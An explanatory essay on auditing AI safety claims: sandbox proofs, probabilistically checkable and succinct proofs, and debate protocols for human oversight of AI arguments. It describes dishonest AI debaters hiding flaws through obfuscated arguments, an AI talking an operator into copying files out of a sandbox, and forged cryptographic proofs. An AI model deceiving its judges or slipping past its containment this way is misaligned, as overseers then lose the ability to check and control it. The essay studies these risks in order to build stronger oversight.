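The last row of the table is the hardest for an auditor because there is no complete list of what a model might leave out. How serious this is depends on the property. For example, the claim that a sandbox never lets an AI write to files outside one folder is about files and system calls, and the operating system has precise records of both. An auditor can write down most of the assumptions, such as that the processor follows its manual, and can attack the boundary with a fuzzer. If a test writes a file outside the folder, everyone can agree that the claim is false.

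A claim that the AI never damages anyone else's systems is still about software, but it is much harder to audit. One participant in the debate over Dickson's objections asked how anyone could prove that a series of ordinary requests from a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. The proof would need a model of that database, including its bugs, and of every other system the program might reach. Claims that involve people are harder still, because people have no code to model.

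The narrow claim is easier to audit because it covers less. For example, a theorem might state that a sandbox prevents the AI inside from moving files out of a folder. The theorem would still be true if the AI persuaded an operator to copy a file out by hand, because the formal model doesn't include the operator.

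## Checking an argument without reading all of it

An auditor who reads 1,000 random steps of a 17-million-step proof has only about a 0.006% chance of finding a single bad step. But a few random samples are enough if the author first rewrites the proof in an encoding that spreads any error over the whole text.

An encoding of this kind is a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. The auditor runs local tests, each of which looks at only a few symbols, and any supposed proof of a false statement fails a large share of them. If each round of tests catches a false proof with probability at least 1/2, the chance that twenty independent rounds all miss it is at most

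$$\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the PCP theorem provides a way to encode proofs for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A test needs to read only three bits of the encoded proof, however long the proof is.

### How an encoding spreads one error

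One way to build such an encoding uses polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so they differ almost everywhere.

Suppose a proof is a list of numbers, and the only rule is that each number must be one more than the last. The author writes 1, 2, 4, so the first step is right and the second is wrong. The polynomial that takes these values at $x = 0, 1, 2$ is $p(x) = 1 + x/2 + x^2/2$. The amount by which a step breaks the rule is

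$$C(x) = p(x+1) - p(x) - 1 = x,$$

which is 0 for the first step ($x = 0$) and 1 for the second ($x = 1$).

If both steps were right, $C$ would be zero at both points and therefore a multiple of $x(x-1)$. So the auditor asks for a polynomial $Q$ with $C(x) = x(x-1)\,Q(x)$ and tests the equation at one random point. No such $Q$ exists here. If the author still offers some $Q$ of degree at most 1, the two sides are different polynomials of degree at most 3, so they agree at no more than three points. An auditor who picks $x$ at random from 1,000 values catches the error at least 99.7% of the time.

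With 17 million steps, the degree is in the tens of millions, so the auditor picks $x$ from a much larger range. If there are $2^{64}$ possible values, the chance of picking a point where a false equation holds is less than one in a billion. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime, which keeps the numbers from growing. A dishonest author might also write down values that don't come from any low-degree polynomial. To detect this, the auditor also compares values at related points, which may take many rounds.

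Nearly all the extra work falls on the author, who must record every step of the check and then compute an encoding longer than the record. The author must also commit to the encoding before learning which points the auditor will test, because an author who already knew the points could make up answers that fit.

### Succinct proofs that a checker accepted

An author can commit to an encoding by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) traces the resulting succinct proofs back to work by Kilian and Micali, and notes that they are already widely used in practice. In the most convenient version, the author computes the test points from the hash, so the auditor doesn't have to take part.

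This lets a dishonest author try again in private. With twenty rounds, an author who tries a million false encodings has about a 61% chance that at least one passes. Using a hundred rounds fixes the problem, because at a billion attempts per second, the first success would take about 40 trillion years on average.

For a formal proof, the author encodes the run of a proof checker. The succinct proof then shows that the author has a formal proof that the checker accepts for a given theorem statement, and the auditor never needs to see that formal proof. Stanford's zkPi project did this for part of Lean's logic. It left out several features, including quotient types, and its developers had to design the checker's arithmetic by hand (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *microLean and macroLean*).

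Wang and colleagues ran nanoda, an independent Lean checker, inside a zkVM called SP1. A zkVM simulates a simple processor and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran a given program correctly. The auditor receives the cryptographic proof with a hash of the checker program, a hash of the input and a fingerprint of the theorem statement. The auditor has to confirm that the program is a faithful copy of nanoda and that the theorem statement is the one they care about, and then run a short verification program.

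| Theorem | Check with Lean | Produce succinct proof | Verify succinct proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple negation implies single negation | 1.2 ms | 15 minutes | 292 ms |
| $n + 0 = 0 + n$ | 2.3 ms | 19 minutes | 274 ms |
| $n + m = m + n$ | 2.6 ms | 16 minutes | 276 ms |

For these tiny theorems, verifying the succinct proof took over 100 times as long as running Lean. But the verification time and proof size (about 4 KB) hardly changed between theorems, because the last stage of the process has a fixed size. Nanoda needed almost 28 minutes on 80 threads to check Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but a succinct proof of that run would probably still take about 0.3 seconds to verify.

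The difficulty is producing it. Even without the final stage, which compresses the proof and hides its contents, the third theorem took 120 seconds, about 46,000 times as long as checking it with Lean. At that ratio, encoding nanoda's run on Alpöge's proof would take the team's machine nearly 200 years. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates from three tiny theorems to a huge one, and many fast machines could share the work.

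A single auditor with a good computer should therefore just run a checker. A succinct proof makes more sense when thousands of people want to verify the same result, or when a company wants to keep its full proof secret. But if the full proof is secret, an auditor who has only the 4 KB succinct proof has to ask the company for a new one whenever developers fix a kernel bug.

An auditor who relies on a succinct proof has to trust the hash function, the cryptographic proof system and the verification program, in addition to the checker that ran inside the zkVM. Google used this technology to show that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a common type of encryption, without revealing the algorithm. Wang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a valid proof that it had an even faster one, though it had no such algorithm.

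Formal verification of the zkVM can reduce this risk, but the work on SP1 so far leaves gaps. A review published by the Ethereum Foundation lists the verification's assumptions, including that the simulated memory is consistent and that certain lookup tables are correct. The proofs about SP1 are in Lean, so they also depend on Lean's kernel being correct.

None of these methods tests the theorem statement, so a speed limit that limits nothing can have a perfectly valid succinct proof.

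### Debate about premises that need judgement

The encoding needs an exact rule for each step, but many premises of a safety argument have none. For example, someone has to judge whether last year's survey of a road is recent enough to rely on. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the PCP theorem fails for computations that consult a black box such as a human judge. The argument's author can encode the answers they claim the judge would give, but the auditor can only check an answer by asking the judge. The auditor has to check all the answers this way if the conclusion depends on every one of them.

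*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Suppose one claims that a vehicle will stay below 20 m/s on a certain route, and the other disputes the premise that the road is flat. The first cites a survey, and the second replies that the survey predates roadworks at kilometre 7. The judge can settle the matter by looking up two dates, without studying the rest of the argument.

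If each round halves the disputed part of an argument, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems believed to need exponential time. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power, because the honest debater has to know which half contains the error.

### When neither side can find the flaw

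Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and their collaborators tried debate with human debaters and judges, often on physics questions. They changed the rules to fix several problems, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration involves prime numbers, and a small version shows how it works. If 10,403 were prime, dividing $2^{10402}$ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 9,296, so 10,403 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal a factor. Now a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the argument into ten subclaims:

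- No number from 2 to 11 divides 10,403.
- No number from 12 to 21 divides it.
- The other eight subclaims continue in the same way up to 101, which is far enough because 102² is more than 10,403.

The honest debater knows that one subclaim is false, but not which. They pick a range at random, the dishonest debater splits it into ten single numbers, and the honest debater picks one of those at random. Their chance of landing on 101, the only factor in the list, is 1 in 100. Any computer can factor 10,403 at once, but nobody knows how to factor the 617-digit number RSA-2048 in a reasonable time, and the honest debater would almost certainly lose a debate about it.

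Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would defeat debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried about the physics debates, where the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. They describe building such an argument by repeatedly choosing a subclaim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The dishonest debater ends up with many plausible assumptions, some of them false, without knowing which.

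Banning long arguments would also rule out honest ones. Barnes and Christiano give two honest physics arguments that each had about 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single part to reach the right verdict, a requirement they consider unreasonable.

A formal proof can't hide an invalid step like this, because a checker goes through every step.

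### Writing the whole argument out

In doubly-efficient debate, the debater making the claim must write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The opponent reads all of it and names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has a million steps, each AI handles all of them and the human checks one. A dishonest debater can't hide a flaw behind a vague subclaim because every step is already written out.

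The judge may also question independent copies of the debaters. For a language model, this means asking the question again with the earlier debate deleted, so that the copy can't adapt its answer to what was said in it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that for an argument with $T$ steps and exact judgements, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs time at most proportional to $T \log T$. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements.

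Human judgements vary, so a second theorem treats each answer as a probability. It requires that changing every judgement's probability by at most $\delta$ changes the conclusion's probability by less than $K\delta$. An argument that needs a hundred independent yes answers meets this requirement only with a large $K$. If each yes has a 99% chance, the conclusion has a 37% chance, and if each has a 98% chance, the conclusion has a 13% chance. Changing each judgement by one percentage point moves the conclusion by about 23 points, so $K$ is at least 23.

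The number of human judgements is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument. It does grow with $K^2$. Even with $K = 1$, the protocol in the 2023 paper compares probabilities so finely that the judge would need about 20 million samples of opinion on the disputed step. A Lean proof of the same theorem has somewhat different constants, and a better protocol might need far fewer samples.

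The requirement to write everything out may be a bigger obstacle. An AI might reach a conclusion through a short argument that uses concepts humans lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a human could judge may then be far too long for the AI to produce.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to splitting arguments into subclaims but change the opponent's task. The debaters are now a prover and an estimator.

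1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover bets that the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, and is paid according to how far it differs from what the new probabilities imply.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement decides the bet.

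In the example with 10,403, the estimator says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that all ten are equally likely. Each subclaim therefore has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks a range and bets that 90% is too low. If it contains no factor, the prover gains 0.1, and otherwise it loses 0.9. The expected gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

The dishonest prover gains nothing on average, even though the estimator never found the factor, but only because the prover doesn't know the factor either. A prover who knew it could gain 0.9 by betting against the last range, so the estimator needs roughly the same abilities as the prover.

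The payments grow from round to round, so that an estimator that lies early loses more when the lie is discovered than it had gained until then. How fast they must grow depends on $\rho$, which measures how fragile the argument is. A split into subclaims is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance.

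An argument might rely on three speed sensors, each with a 1% chance of not working. If the argument needs all three, its chance of failing can be up to 3%, so $\rho = 3$. If it needs only a majority, it fails only when at least two sensors fail at once, which has a chance of at most 1.5%, so $\rho = 1.5$.

The main theorem has two parts. Let $d$ be the number of times the argument is split. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is $\rho$-stable, an honest prover can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator. And for every prover strategy there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

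$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the estimator does more work. A prover who answers correctly only 80% of the time therefore gets at most 80% of what an honest one can count on, plus $\eta$. Training on these payoffs should favour correct answers.

The estimator's work is at most proportional to $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round and $n$ is the length of the question. With $q = 3$, $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.002$, this is about 38 billion times $n$, measured in calls to the prover's abilities. The formula is an upper limit, so the actual work could be much lower. But the effort of the two sides is "comparable" only in the loose sense that complexity theorists use.

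Stability determines whether the method saves any work. Getting a useful training signal takes roughly $\rho^d$ debates. With three subclaims per round and ten rounds, that is about 58 debates if it is enough for a majority of the subclaims to be true each time, and 59,049 if all three must be true. The full argument has 59,049 final claims, so in the second case it would be simpler to judge all of them.

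Many safety arguments are of that second type. The speed controller is safe only if the network is the right one, the sensor works and the road is flat. An honest prover with such an argument may lose the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol then rejects a true claim instead of accepting a false one. Barnes and Christiano had earlier reached a similar conclusion, that we can trust only arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

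### What an auditor can conclude from a debate

The prover-estimator theorem is about averages over many questions, but an auditor usually has one system and one claim, and the answer could be wrong in that case. The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs it by a procedure that needs the true answers, so in practice training has to find one some other way. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

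Experimental evidence on debate is mixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 showing some signs that debate helps judges, usually language models, answer standard test questions more accurately. This is encouraging, but these questions are a weak test of whether a debater can deliberately hide a flaw. People in Barnes and Christiano's trials looked for ways to cheat and found one.

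Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth. This is a problem for an auditor whose model is weaker than the developer's. Using a second copy of the developer's model would make the two systems equally able, but both copies would probably miss the same errors.

Their alternative uses a single prover and works if the conclusion stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong. Suppose an argument rests on 10,000 human answers and its conclusion holds with up to 500 errors. If more than 500 of the prover's claimed answers are wrong, checking 90 at random will find at least one error with probability 99%. A cryptographic proof can show that the conclusion follows from the claimed answers, so the auditor needs only the 90 checks.

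Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making arguments robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes but not with a mistake that most people share. It also can't make a conclusion robust if one bad premise can overturn it. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method of this kind works for all computations.

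| Method | What the author or AI supplies | What the auditor does | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistically checkable proof | An encoding of the whole formal proof | Tests a few random points | A wrong statement or model |
| Succinct proof of checking | A few kilobytes, after encoding the checker's whole run | Compares hashes and runs a verifier | The same, plus bugs in the checker, zkVM or cryptography |
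| Single prover with a robust argument | All the claimed human answers, and a proof that the conclusion follows | Checks a random sample of answers | Mistakes that most people share |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The full argument, and an opponent who reads it all | Judges one disputed step, perhaps many times | A flaw the opponent misses, or mistakes that most people share |
| Prover-estimator debate | Subclaims, probabilities and bets | Judges the last claim in each of many debates | Wrong answers in unusual cases |

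An auditor can combine these methods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the others. For the speed controller, a kernel would check the induction and the braking lemma, and the debate would cover the claims about the sensor and the road. But the controller has only about half a dozen informal premises, so an auditor can examine each one directly. Debate would be more useful when a claim about a language model depends on thousands of informal judgements. It would work best if no single judgement could overturn the conclusion.
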